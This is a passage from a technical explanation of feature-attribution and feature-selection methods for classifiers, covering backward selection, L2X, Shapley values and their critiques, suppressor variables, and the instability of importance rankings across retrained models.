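| Redundancy | "Las", "Vegas" | 0.73 | "Las", "winner" | 0.89 |
| Complementarity | Time of day, one country | 0.60 | Both countries | 0.95 |

Removal scores, which start from the full input, work in the fraud example. Removing either country lowers the log-odds by 4.2 bits, while removing the time of day lowers them by only 0.6. Removal scores also happen to give a good pair in the spam example, because "winner" ranks first and either of the other words can rank second.

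The five-input example from John and colleagues combines redundancy with complementarity, and both kinds of score fail. Each input scores zero on its own. Only X₁ has a removal score above zero, because X₂ and X₄ can replace each other. But X₁ alone leaves the class probability at 0.5, and the other four inputs tie for second place. Either X₂ or X₄ would complete the set, but the other two are irrelevant, so a random tie-break picks an irrelevant input half the time. Shapley values would give X₂ and X₄ some credit.

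Dropping correlated items can discard useful information. Guyon and Elisseeff consider two measurements that average 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 1. The measurements are correlated because both depend on the class, but averaging them reduces the noise. With equally common classes, this lowers the error rate from 16% to 8%. If the two errors were identical, the second measurement would add nothing. Items are redundant because of their dependence within each class, which a correlation over the whole dataset doesn't show.

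### Letting the classifier decide where to stop

Instead of fixing k in advance, one can add items in ranked order and stop as soon as the classifier makes the original prediction. Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *VisionLogic*, do this for image classifiers. The method ranks internal features, which are the numbers that the network computes from an image and passes to its final linear layer. It has four steps:

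1. Multiply each feature's value by its weight for the predicted class.
2. Sort the features by this product, largest first.
3. Starting from the constants of the final layer, add each feature's contributions to the logits of all classes.
4. Stop when the predicted class has the highest logit.

The method takes little compute because it runs the network only once. Sorting d features takes about d log d operations, and updating the logits of C classes takes at most about C × d. By construction, the final layer makes the same prediction if the remaining features are set to zero. This meets the same-decision standard, but the predicted class's probability may be very different from the original.

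The set is also not always the smallest. Suppose the constants are zero and one feature adds 5 to the predicted class and 6 to a rival, while another adds 3 to the predicted class and nothing to the rival. The method starts with the first feature, which puts the rival ahead, and then adds the second, although the second alone would have been enough. With two classes, sorting features by the difference between their contributions to the two logits would fix this, by the proof for additive scores, but with a thousand classes the best order can differ from one rival to another.

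In Geng and colleagues' ImageNet tests, the median number of selected features was one for ResNet-50, three for ViT-B/16, four for ConvNeXt-Base and seven for Swin-T. These numbers are small partly because each feature summarises a lot of the image. To connect a feature to the input, the method blurs regions of the image until the feature's value crosses a threshold fitted for that class. It accepts the first region that achieves this, so the region may be larger than necessary.

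### Backward selection

Carter and colleagues avoid relying on a single ranking by rescoring the items after every removal. Their algorithm finds what they call a sufficient input subset:

1. Start with the full input and replace one item at a time with its average value.
2. Permanently mask the item whose replacement leaves the class probability highest.
3. Repeat with the remaining items until every item is masked.
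4. Restore the items in reverse order, starting with the last one masked, until the class probability reaches the threshold.

In the spam example with a threshold of 0.85, the algorithm can mask "Las" first with no loss, because "Vegas" is still there, and it then keeps "Vegas" and "winner". In the fraud example, it masks the time of day first and keeps both countries. In the five-input example, it never masks both X₂ and X₄ while X₁ is still present, unless nothing else is left to remove. Rescoring produces these results by raising one duplicate's score as soon as the other is masked.

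The algorithm masks every input before it builds the set because the class probability can fall and then recover. For one handwritten 9, the probability dropped below the threshold of 0.7, then rose above it as the algorithm masked more pixels. Stopping at the first drop below 0.7 would have produced a much larger set.

The algorithm finds further sets by masking the first one and repeating the search on the remaining items, until those items no longer reach the threshold. This addresses the other way premise 3 can fail, which is when the prediction would have been the same without the listed items. If a bank's model refuses an applicant on two separate grounds, the algorithm returns two sets, whereas removal scores give every item zero.

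Carter and colleagues prove that dropping any single item from a set lowers the probability below the threshold, and that masking all the sets together changes the decision. They don't guarantee the smallest possible set. Suppose the fraud detector also receives as input the customer's report that the card was stolen, which alone gives a fraud probability of 0.90. Without this report, the two countries still give 0.95, so the algorithm masks the report before either country. The first set therefore contains both countries, even though the report alone would pass a threshold of 0.85. The report becomes the second set.

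Finding one set among 100 words takes 5,050 runs of the classifier, compared with 101 for simple removal scores. The researchers measured the benefit on a recurrent network that predicts how a beer reviewer will rate the aroma. For each way of ordering the words, they kept the shortest list that reached a predicted rating of 0.85:

| Order of the words | Median share of the review | Largest share |
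|---|---|---|
| Backward selection | 3.9% | 17.3% |
| Removal scores | 5.1% | 18.3% |
| LIME | 7.2% | 84.0% |
| Integrated Gradients | 7.7% | 89.7% |

Removal scores did fairly well, which suggests that most of these reviews contained few strong interactions. The comparison is less fair to Integrated Gradients. The researchers ignored the signs of its scores, so words that lowered the rating could rank near the top.

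Some of the selected sets look odd, such as "creme brulee brulee". With about 96% of the review masked, the input is very different from anything in the training data. The set is sufficient for this network, but a person reading only those words might not predict the same rating.

### Training a model to select

Backward selection starts from scratch for every input. L2X, the method in *Learning to Explain*, trains a neural network once to select k items from any input. Its objective is the mutual information between the values of the selected items, X_S, and the classifier's output Y, which measures how much knowing these values reduces uncertainty about the output:

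I(X_S; Y) = E[log p(Y | X_S)] + constant

The constant is the uncertainty about Y before seeing any items, which doesn't depend on the selection. Maximising the mutual information therefore means choosing items that make the classifier's output as probable as possible on average. Chen and colleagues prove that an ideal selector would choose, for each input, the set of k items that gives the output the highest expected log-probability. Because this scores the items as a group, the selector could favour a complementary pair and avoid duplicates.

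The exact value of p(Y | X_S) is usually unknown, and a network cannot easily learn from a hard choice between items. L2X therefore trains two networks together:

1. The selector reads the full input and gives each item a weight.
2. A random procedure draws k items, favouring those with high weights. During training, it uses fractions between 0 and 1 in place of a strict yes or no, so that small changes in the weights have a measurable effect.
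3. The predictor receives the input multiplied by these fractions and estimates the original classifier's output.
4. Training adjusts both networks to increase the log-probability that the predictor gives to that output.

The predictor's average log-probability, plus the constant, cannot exceed the true mutual information, so training increases a lower bound on the objective. After training, L2X sorts the items by weight and reports the top k. The explanation is still a ranked list with a cut-off, but the selector has learned the weights for groups of items. L2X runs the selector once per explanation, while LIME and a common version of SHAP run the original classifier thousands of times.

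One test used ten inputs, but the class depended only on the product of the first two, a continuous version of exclusive-or. L2X found the relevant pair about as well as SHAP and DeepLIFT (a gradient-like method for neural networks) and better than the other methods tested. When the original classifier was given only the ten words that L2X had selected from each film review, it made the same prediction as it had from the full text for just over 90% of the reviews. For images of the digits 3 and 8, with only four of the 49 patches in each image, the figure was 95.8%.

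These are averages, and L2X makes no guarantee for any one prediction. In almost a tenth of the film reviews, the ten words did not even lead the classifier to the same decision as the full review. Because k is fixed, an obvious review also gets as many words as a difficult one. One could check each selection by running the classifier on it and adding words until it makes the original prediction again, which would take a few more runs. That check would not catch a selector that encodes the class in its choice of items, which is possible even with a single pixel.

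## Shapley values: averaging an input's contribution over subsets

Removing one item at a time fails when several items could each produce the prediction alone, and scoring items alone fails when they matter only together. The Shapley value covers both cases because it averages an item's contribution over all subsets of the other items. This fixes several of the earlier cases in which premise 3, that the first k items together account for the prediction, failed. But the Shapley value divides credit among items, and the k items with the most credit are not always the best set of k.

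### The definition and its axioms

Lloyd Shapley devised the value in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. In an explanation, the players are the input items. For any subset S of the n items, let v(S) be the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the predicted class when it knows only the items in S. The Shapley value of item i is then:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

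The sum runs over all subsets S that do not contain i. The first bracket is the fraction of all possible orders that place exactly the items in S before i. The second is the change in log-probability when item i is added to S. The result is item i's average contribution over all the orders in which the items can be revealed.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, list four axioms that only this formula satisfies together:

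- *Efficiency.* The values add up to the whole change, from knowing no items to knowing all of them.
- *Symmetry.* Two items that make the same difference to every subset get equal values.
- *Dummy.* An item that makes no difference to any subset gets zero.
- *Additivity.* If the quantity to divide is the sum of two others, each item's value is the sum of its values for those two.

With log-probability, the total to divide among the inputs is log p(y|x) − log p(y), where p(y) is the class probability when the classifier is given no information about the input. This total stays finite even when p(y|x) = 1, whereas log-odds would be infinite.

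The formula doesn't specify how to remove the items outside S. The examples below use conditional averaging. An exact calculation requires every subset, so Štrumbelj and Kononenko estimate the values from a random sample of orderings of the items.

### Two words that are each enough

Suppose a filter flags any email that contains "lottery" or "jackpot", and a particular email contains both. Each word appears in half of all emails, independently of the other. Removing either word leaves the probability of a flag at 1, so both words have a removal score of 0.

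The probability of a flag is 0.75 if the filter is given neither word and 1 if it is given at least one. Whichever word comes first therefore adds 0.25, and the other adds nothing. Each word comes first in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 0.125 in probability. In log-probability, the total is log₂(1/0.75), or about 0.42 bits, and each word gets about 0.21 bits.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko used this example, in the form "1 OR 1", to criticise earlier methods that removed one item at a time, including one Kononenko had co-developed. They also derived the values from interactions between items. Each word alone contributes 0.25, but the two together also contribute 0.25, so their interaction is −0.25. The Shapley value splits every interaction equally among the items involved, which leaves each word with 0.25 − 0.125 = 0.125.

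Averaging also breaks the ties in two earlier examples. In Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko's Boolean rule, every removal score was zero when both conditions for class 1 failed. The Shapley values are 0.28 bits for A1 and 0.07 for each of the others, and A1's value alone guarantees class 0. In the five-input example from John and colleagues, X₁ gets 0.67 bits, X₂ and X₄ get 0.17 each, and the two irrelevant inputs get zero. The top two inputs are then a sufficient pair whether X₂ or X₄ is ranked second.

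### Fair shares and the best set

Duplicated items share their credit, which can push all of them down the list. Suppose half of all mail is spam, and a spam email contains a five-word phrase whose words occur only together. The phrase is 16 times as common in spam as in legitimate mail, so it adds 4 bits to the log-odds of spam. The email also contains "urgent" and "wire", which are independent evidence and add 1 bit each. Shapley values computed on log-odds split the phrase's 4 bits equally, giving each of its words 0.8 bits, so "urgent" and "wire" rank highest. Those two words together give a spam probability of 0.80, while a single word of the phrase gives 0.94. The best pair, one word of the phrase and either "urgent" or "wire", gives 0.97.

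If we divide up the log-probability instead, the phrase's words rank first, with 0.16 bits each, ahead of "urgent" and "wire" with 0.09. But the top two words both come from the phrase, and the second adds nothing to the first.

*Feature Importance* (Verdinelli and Wasserman, 2023) describes a property of Shapley values that explains these failures. Shapley values are the scores whose sums best fit the values of all the subsets by weighted least squares. Sorting by them finds the best set only if those sums are accurate enough. In log-odds, the sum for "urgent" and one word of the phrase is 1.8 bits, but the pair's value is 5 bits. The weights also favour very small and very large subsets. With ten items, a subset of one or nine counts 70 times as much as a subset of five, so the fit can be poor for the medium-sized sets that an explanation might report.

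### The argument from irrelevant inputs

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, make a stronger objection, that Shapley values can give the most credit to an input that doesn't matter. Their argument has five steps:

1. A rigorous selection is a minimal sufficient set by the guarantee standard, so dropping any member loses the guarantee.
2. An input is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set, and irrelevant if it belongs to none.
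3. An irrelevant input is never necessary, either for keeping the prediction or for changing it.
4. A measure of importance should therefore give irrelevant inputs zero and never rank them above relevant ones.
5. For some classifiers, Shapley values rank an irrelevant input above every relevant one.

Steps 1 and 2 are definitions. Step 3 is a theorem, because an input is relevant exactly when it belongs to a minimal set of inputs that can change the prediction. Huang and Marques-Silva prove step 5 by constructing such a classifier for any number of inputs from four up. The dispute is therefore about step 4.

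Their four-input classifier works like an alarm that sounds if its power is on and exactly one of three sensors has failed. When the power is on and all three sensors work, the alarm is silent. The three working sensors would guarantee silence even with the power off. If any sensor's state were unknown, it might have failed and set off the alarm, so the three sensors are the only minimal sufficient set and the power is irrelevant.

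All 16 combinations are equally common. How much the power changes the probability of silence depends on how many sensors the classifier already knows to be working:

| Working sensors already known | Silence, power unknown | Silence, power on | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.81 | 0.63 | −0.19 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | −0.25 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.50 | −0.25 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The four rows are equally likely across all orders, so the Shapley value of the power is −0.17. Each sensor's value is +0.12. In log-probability, the values are −0.39 bits for the power and +0.23 bits for each sensor. The power ranks first by absolute size, even though it is irrelevant.

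However, the power ranks last by signed score, and the top three items are exactly the minimal sufficient set. Its negative score also makes sense, because having the power on makes silence less likely until all three sensors are known to work. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, reject this defence because the power is necessary neither for the silence nor for ending it. They also find cases in which the two inputs' scores have the same sign, so separating positive from negative scores doesn't always help.

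They checked all 65,534 non-constant Boolean functions of four inputs to see how common the problem is. In 62% of the functions, an irrelevant input had a larger absolute Shapley value than a relevant one in at least one of the 16 possible cases. The problem is less common for single predictions. It affected at most about 10% of the cases across all the functions, and an irrelevant input ranked first in fewer than 0.2% of them.

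The problem also occurs in classifiers that other researchers had published. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, found it for 151 of the 768 possible patients in a decision tree that diagnoses meningitis. For one patient, age together with either the place of residence or the absence of vomiting guaranteed the diagnosis. The absence of petechiae, small spots caused by bleeding under the skin, was irrelevant but scored −0.14, while residence and vomiting each scored 0.04. A doctor might want to see the score for petechiae, because they are a sign of the disease and their absence counts against the diagnosis. In another case, which is harder to defend, the patient's gender was irrelevant but scored 0.0004, while the place of residence was relevant but scored zero.

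The paper's hand-built examples with more than two classes are weaker evidence, because they average the class numbers, treating them as quantities. In one example, the classifier predicts class 1 exactly when the first input is 1, and the other inputs only decide between classes 0, 2 and 3. Averaging the class numbers ranks the first input last. Setting v(S) to the probability of class 1 gives the first input all the credit and the others zero. The same change removes the problem from all five of these examples.

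### The reply and the corrected scores

One reply to Huang and Marques-Silva is that attribution and selection measure different things, so they can disagree without either being wrong. Huang and Marques-Silva answer that they cannot think of any meaning for the scores that would stop these examples from misleading people. They also argue that defenders of the method are bound by Štrumbelj and Kononenko's statement that a feature with "no influence on the prediction" gets a contribution of zero.

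That statement paraphrases the dummy axiom, which covers only items that make no difference to any subset. The alarm's power makes a difference to several subsets, so its score doesn't violate the axiom. Huang and Marques-Silva acknowledge that "influence" had no formal definition and rely on its ordinary meaning. Their examples show that a large Shapley value is no evidence that an input helps to guarantee a prediction, but not that it mismeasures how much an input changes the probability on average. Step 4 therefore holds only for readers who want to know what guarantees the prediction.

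Later work in this line blamed the choice of v instead of the Shapley formula. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) argues that this choice alone causes the known problems. *The Explanation Game* (2025) in effect sets v(S) to 1 if the inputs in S guarantee the prediction and 0 if they don't, so an input gets credit when adding it to a set makes the set sufficient. Each sensor of the alarm then gets one third and the power gets zero. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) requires in general that a score be zero for irrelevant inputs and for no others.

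*Shapley Revisited* (2025) points out that deciding whether an input is relevant is NP-hard even for very simple kinds of classifier, so no score that meets the requirement can be fast to compute in general. The corrected scores also don't show that the missing petechiae counted against meningitis.

They don't make premise 3 true either. Suppose a filter flags an email if it contains "free" with either "gift" or "prize", or "urgent" with either "bank" or "account", and an email contains all six words. The corrected scores are 0.3 each for "free" and "urgent" and 0.1 for each of the others. The top two words, "free" and "urgent", don't guarantee a flag together, but "free" and "gift" do. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (2023) builds scores from the minimal sufficient sets instead. But counting how many of these sets contain each word would give the same top two here, because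 "free" and "urgent" each belong to two sets and the other words to one.

### Additivity and correlated inputs

Kumar et al. (2020) question the additivity axiom in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. The claim that the Shapley value is the only fair division depends on this axiom, because other ways of dividing the credit satisfy the remaining ones. The axiom suits models that are sums. If a model is a weighted sum of independent inputs, each input's Shapley value is its weight times the difference between its value and its average.

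Shapley values are much less informative for a product. Suppose a model multiplies independent inputs that each average zero. If any input is unknown, the expected product is zero, so only the complete set has any value and every input gets an equal share. For inputs of 10 and 0.1, the product is 1 and each gets 0.5. This division is reasonable, since knowing either input alone leaves the expected product at zero. But it doesn't rank the inputs, even though increasing the second by 1 would raise the product by 10, while the same increase in the first would raise it by only 0.1.

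Kumar and colleagues also show that duplicating an input changes the credit of the others. Suppose the filter for "lottery" and "jackpot" receives a third input that always equals the second. The filter's output for every real email is unchanged, but all three inputs now get 0.083. The credit for "lottery" therefore falls from 0.125, while "jackpot" and its copy together rise to 0.167. The ranking thus depends on how the analyst divides the input into items, such as whether a word counts as one item or as two tokens.

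Verdinelli and Wasserman examine how correlated inputs affect rankings for a whole dataset, where v(S) measures how well the inputs in S can predict the outcome. They argue that Shapley values don't solve the problem of correlated inputs. If a linear model uses only one of d identical inputs, each gets 1/d of the importance. The unused copies therefore get as much credit as the used one, and when there are many copies, none seems to matter. Leaving out one input at a time also fails, because it gives all of them zero importance.

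The two statisticians still recommend leaving out one input at a time, with an adjustment for how well the others predict it. This score takes much less computation than a Shapley value. Without the adjustment, it means the increase in prediction error when the input is left out. They see no comparable meaning in a Shapley value of 7.2. Completely removing the effect of correlation would bring back the problem of extrapolating to combinations of inputs that rarely occur.

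### Bilodeau's impossibility theorem

People often use an attribution to predict what would happen if an input changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' survival. Their theorem shows that such conclusions can be no more reliable than guessing. It has three conditions:

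- The attribution method is complete (its scores add up to the output minus the average output for a set of baseline inputs). It is also linear, meaning that if the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input gets the score it would get alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients meet both conditions.
- The input in question can vary continuously around its present value, and some baseline inputs lie outside the range of changes that the user is asking about.
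- The family of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

Under these conditions, any behaviour near the input can occur with any score in some model. Suppose a loan model's only input is income. Completeness then requires income's score to equal the model's output minus the baseline average. If the model gives an applicant a 0.6 probability of approval and the baseline average is 0.4, income scores 0.2. The probability could still rise or fall with a small increase in income, because the model's outputs for very different incomes can keep the average at 0.4 in both cases.

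Now suppose someone uses the score to decide between two hypotheses about the model, for example that approval becomes more likely with a higher income or less likely. Specificity is the lowest probability of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, across all models that fit it, and sensitivity is the lowest probability of rejecting it when the second is true. The theorem states that:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

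A coin flip that ignores the score achieves equality, with 0.5 for both. Using the score is therefore not guaranteed to beat guessing about which way to change an input, or about whether the model responds to it at all. Kumar and colleagues give an example of a misleading positive score. For the model 2 − (x − 1)², with x normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, x = 1 has a Shapley value of +2. But the output is already at its maximum, so any change to x lowers it.

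The theorem concerns the worst case, which may not arise in real networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten neural networks on each of several standard datasets and changed one input at a time. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing at identifying the better direction of change and at detecting whether the output was sensitive to an input. On simple tabular data, methods that use only the model's behaviour near the input, such as its gradient, could do better. On images, every method was about as good as guessing.

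Several uses of attributions fall outside the theorem. If the model is known to be linear, the scores do identify its behaviour. The gradient is reliable for very small changes, and the theorem doesn't cover it because it isn't complete. The theorem also doesn't apply to words that are either present or absent, since these can't vary continuously. The gap between credit and effect still exists there: "lottery" and "jackpot" each have a Shapley value of 0.21 bits, yet deleting either one alone changes nothing. Finally, the theorem is no objection to using the scores to divide up the difference between a prediction and its baseline.

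To learn the effect of a change, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend making the change and rerunning the model as many times as necessary. The same approach works for premise 3, since testing the classifier on the top k items alone takes far fewer runs than computing the Shapley values used to rank them.

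## Influence on the model, association with the label, and stability

According to premise 4, the order of a ranking shows what the model relies on. Readers often infer more. A doctor who sees an item at the top of a list may conclude that the classifier uses it, that it is more common in patients with the disease, or that it causes the disease. Verdinelli and Wasserman treat these as separate kinds of importance. For age, they would be how much it affected a prediction, how much it matters in the process that generated the data, and how the outcome would have changed if the patient had been five years younger. A score that correctly measures one of these can still mislead readers about the others.

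### Use, association and cause

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give an example in which the three come apart. A blood test checks for diabetes, which 15% of the patients have, but the patients have eaten breakfast against instructions. Their glucose reading is:

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 (if diabetic) + random error

The carbohydrates in the breakfast average 60 grams, with a standard deviation of 25, and are unrelated to whether the patient has diabetes. The random error has a standard deviation of 10. For a reading of 130, the probability of diabetes is 0.18 if the carbohydrate content is unknown. It is 0.99 if the breakfast is known to have contained 20 grams of carbohydrates, and 0.0004 if it is known to have contained 100 grams.

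Suppose that a classifier has learned these probabilities, and that it also receives the glucose reading in a second unit, which it ignores:

| Input item | Used by the classifier | Associated with diabetes | Cause of diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose reading | Yes | Yes | No |
| Carbohydrates at breakfast | Yes | No | No |
| Reading in the second unit | No | Yes | No |

The classifier is as accurate as these data allow, even though none of the three items causes diabetes. Skipping breakfast would lower the reading but would not cure the disease.

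The case in the third row also occurs in real data. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. They left out body mass index, but Shapley values with conditional averaging still gave it credit because it correlates with the other inputs. Overall averaging gave it zero. The credit would be misleading as a description of the model's formula, but it could help an auditor find out whether a model depends indirectly on a sensitive attribute that its developers excluded.

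### A suppressor at the top of the ranking

The carbohydrates are a suppressor, an input unrelated to the label by itself that helps prediction by cancelling noise in another input. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analyse a minimal example that Stefan Haufe and co-workers published in 2014. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the classifier receives two inputs:

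x₁ = y + noise

x₂ = noise

x₁ and x₂ contain the same noise, so x₁ − x₂ recovers the label exactly. The weights, 1 and −1, are equal in size, and *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives this as a reason not to read weights as importance.

Suppose the noise follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and take a case with x₁ = −0.5 and x₂ = −1.5. The difference is 1, so the label is +1. With conditional averaging, the probability of this label depends on the known inputs as follows:

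| Known inputs | Probability of +1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.50 |
| x₂ | 0.50 |
| x₁ | 0.27 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 1 |

By itself, x₂ has a likelihood ratio of 1, so its weight of evidence is zero. Once x₁ is known, x₂ reverses the prediction, because it shows that strongly negative noise pulled x₁ below zero. The removal scores in log-probability are 1.9 bits for x₂ and 1 bit for x₁, and the Shapley values are 0.95 bits and 0.05 bits. Both methods therefore rank x₂ first, even though it carries no information about the label by itself.

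If the two noise terms are only correlated, the best linear classifier still uses x₂. The size of x₂'s weight divided by the size of x₁'s equals the correlation times σ₁/σ₂, where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the noise in x₁ and x₂. With a correlation of 0.8 and σ₁ three times σ₂, x₂'s weight is 2.4 times the size of x₁'s. Wilming and colleagues derived formulas for many explanation methods on this problem and found that most of the methods give x₂ a non-zero score.

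### Is the high rank an error?

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) argues that methods which credit suppressors are unfit for most of their uses. It proposes the statistical association property as a minimum requirement, meaning that a method may give an item a non-zero score only if the item is associated with the label. Suppose a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure varies with age, so a good classifier uses age to adjust the reading. A doctor who sees age near the top of the list might reject the classifier, and a researcher might start looking for an effect of ageing on the disease. Similarly, a hiring model may give weight to a protected attribute to remove that attribute's influence on another input.

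Chen, Janizek and colleagues had earlier argued that the right score depends on its purpose. In one experiment, they explained a logistic regression model of loan defaults by ranking each applicant's inputs, then replaced the highest-ranked inputs one by one with their average values. The predicted risk fell much faster when the ranking came from overall averaging, which credits only inputs that the model uses. In another experiment, they used real measurements of 1,000 genes to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of them. Conditional averaging found more of the 40, because it gave some credit to relevant genes that the fitted model had left out in favour of correlated ones. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) likewise treats the two procedures as answers to different questions.

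Conditional and overall averaging both rank x₂ first, so choosing between them does not settle the dispute about suppressors. Conditional averaging gave x₂ its 0.95 bits. Overall averaging, applied to x₁ − x₂, gives x₂ a score of +1.5 and x₁ a score of −0.5.

The high rank correctly shows that the model uses x₂, since changing x₂ changes the output. It would be wrong as a measure of x₂'s association with the label, and it is not evidence of a fault in the model. *Feature salience* (2026) makes the last point about watermarks in images. If a watermark is equally common in both classes and the model uses it only to cancel noise, "correcting" the model would be unnecessary and could make it less accurate.

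Saying that a classifier "uses" an input can mean that its prediction changes when the record is edited, or that it changes when the patient's actual behavior does. If someone enters a false breakfast into the diabetes classifier's record, the prediction changes. But if the patient really eats more, the glucose reading also rises, the two effects cancel, and the prediction stays the same on average. Removal scores measure the effect of editing the record, which is relevant to a data-entry error but not to advice for the patient.

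Scoring each input separately is one way to meet the association requirement. The activation pattern, which Haufe and co-workers proposed in 2014, uses each input's covariance with the classifier's output, which is zero for x₂. But Martin and Haufe point out that such scores miss inputs that are informative only in combination, like the card and purchase countries in the fraud example.

cc-Shapley still averages over subsets but treats the other inputs as if someone had set their values instead of observing them. If someone had set the glucose value, it would carry no information about diabetes or breakfast, so knowing the breakfast would not change the probability of diabetes. The carbohydrates therefore score zero, while glucose keeps its credit. The method requires a diagram of what causes what, which analysts often lack. Its scores also describe the data rather than the classifier, which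 does use the carbohydrates.

It is unclear how often suppressors distort explanations in practice. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found that various methods failed to reject them in simulated data, but noted that the effect is hard to estimate for real applications and may vary a lot between fields.

### Why retraining can change the order

A ranking can be correct for one model and wrong for another trained on the same data. Since "Las" and "Vegas" always occur together, a spam filter might use only "Las" after one training run and only "Vegas" after another. The two filters would treat every real email identically, but ranking the words by deleting one at a time would give opposite orders.

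Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turn this observation into a theorem about collinear inputs, meaning inputs that are correlated with one another. It concerns three properties of a ranking:

- *Faithful.* If one item has a higher score than another in a model, it ranks above the other.
- *Stable.* The ranking is the same for every model that the training procedure could produce.
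- *Complete.* The ranking puts any two items in order, without ties. This is unrelated to the completeness of Integrated Gradients.

The theorem assumes the Rashomon property: for any two collinear items A and B, training can produce a model f in which A has the higher score and a model g in which B does. No ranking can then have all three properties. The proof takes four steps:

1. Suppose a ranking is faithful, stable and complete.
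2. Because it is complete, it puts one of the two items first, say A.
3. Because it is stable, it also puts A first for model g.
4. But B has the higher score in g, so a faithful ranking must put B first, which is a contradiction. If the ranking had put B first, model f would give the same contradiction.

Caraker and colleagues also verified the proof in Lean, a proof-checking language. The logic is simple, since no fixed order can agree with two models that rank the items differently. The theorem's importance therefore depends on how often the Rashomon property holds. It holds if the two items are interchangeable in the data and the training procedure has no built-in preference between them. Swapping their roles in a trained model then gives an equally accurate model with the two scores exchanged.

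Real inputs are rarely interchangeable, and correlation alone does not make them so. In data on 32,581 loans from Lending Club, the borrower's age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age contributed about three times as much to the predictions. Retraining never produced an unstable pair of inputs in this dataset.

The type of model also matters. Gradient boosting builds many small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the earlier ones. If the first tree happens to choose A, it uses up much of the signal that A and B share, leaving less for B. For a correlation of 0.9, an idealised formula predicts that A will appear in 5.3 times as many splits as B. The measured ratio was 2.0 for trees with a single split and 1.3 for trees of depth three, so the effect exists but the formula greatly overstates it. In a random forest the trees train independently, so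 the imbalance tends to average out as the number of trees grows.

### A survey of 77 datasets

Caraker and colleagues trained 20 gradient-boosting models on each of 77 public datasets, changing only the random seed. They ranked inputs by average absolute SHAP value and compared the order of every pair with a correlation above 0.5. They called a dataset unstable if, for at least one such pair, the less common order appeared in more than 10% of the models. Overall, 52 datasets (68%) were unstable, including 35% of those with fewer than 20 inputs and 93% of those with 20 or more.

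One of the clearest cases was the Wisconsin Breast Cancer data, where the worst perimeter and the worst area of the cells have a correlation of 0.98. Their order flipped 48% of the time across 50 models, so if a study had trained only one model, which of the two it reported as more important would have been little more than chance.

A single unstable pair is enough for a dataset to count as unstable, even if both inputs are near the bottom of the ranking, so the 68% doesn't mean that most published top-k lists are unreliable. The researchers call the figure a conservative lower bound, because 20 models will miss most pairs whose true flip rate is exactly 10%. But false alarms are also possible. By their calculation, a pair with a true rate of 5% has a 7.5% chance of exceeding the threshold. A dataset with 20 such pairs would have a 79% chance of counting as unstable if the pairs were independent.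 False alarms probably account for part of the difference between small and large datasets.

### Averaging models and reporting ties

Caraker and colleagues propose a remedy called DASH, which gives up completeness. It trains several models, averages each item's score over them, and reports a tie between two items when their average difference is too small relative to its variation. In simulated data with a correlation of 0.9, averaging 25 models reduced the flip rate from 19% to 4%.

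The closer two scores are, the more models it takes to rank them reliably. If the average difference between two scores is Δ and its standard deviation across models is σ, keeping the flip rate to 5% takes about 2.7 × σ²/Δ² models. For the worst perimeter and worst area, this is about 120. With fewer models, two scores may appear tied even though they differ.

One of the two main objections to applying the theorem to explanations of single predictions is that its scores are averages over a dataset. Caraker and colleagues reply that rankings for single cases are on average at least as unstable. They assume that averaging over cases reduces random variation without changing the gap between two scores, but averaging can also shrink the gap. Suppose A contributes 2 bits and B nothing in half of all cases, and the reverse in the other half. Their averages are tied, so tiny differences between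 models can reverse the order of the averages, while the order within each case stays the same from model to model. The four-step proof does apply to a single case, though, if two models score its items in opposite orders, as the two spam filters do.

The other objection is that retrained models may really differ. If one filter uses "Las" and the other uses "Vegas", premise 4 requires their rankings to differ. Caraker and colleagues accept that a fixed model has a reproducible ranking and that SHAP correctly computes each model's Shapley values. Their theorem is a reason not to generalise from one model to the data or to the next version of the model. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, by contrast, limits what scores reveal about a single model's behaviour.

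Averaging can therefore stabilise an explanation by making it less accurate about the model in use. In a simulation with five correlated kinds of income, the main reason given to 43% of 6,602 refused loan applicants would have depended on which of 25 models the lender used. DASH gave every applicant a stable main reason, counting ties. But if the lender's model relied on salary, a notice that listed salary and bonus as tied would misdescribe the decision.

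### Sampling noise in a fixed model

Rankings can also change between runs even when the model stays the same, because many tools estimate their scores from random samples. SHAP usually samples subsets of the inputs at random and fills in the values of the left-out inputs at random. LIME fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs for random variations of the input and uses the linear model's coefficients as scores. Taking more samples reduces this noise but doesn't remove differences between the rankings from two trained models.

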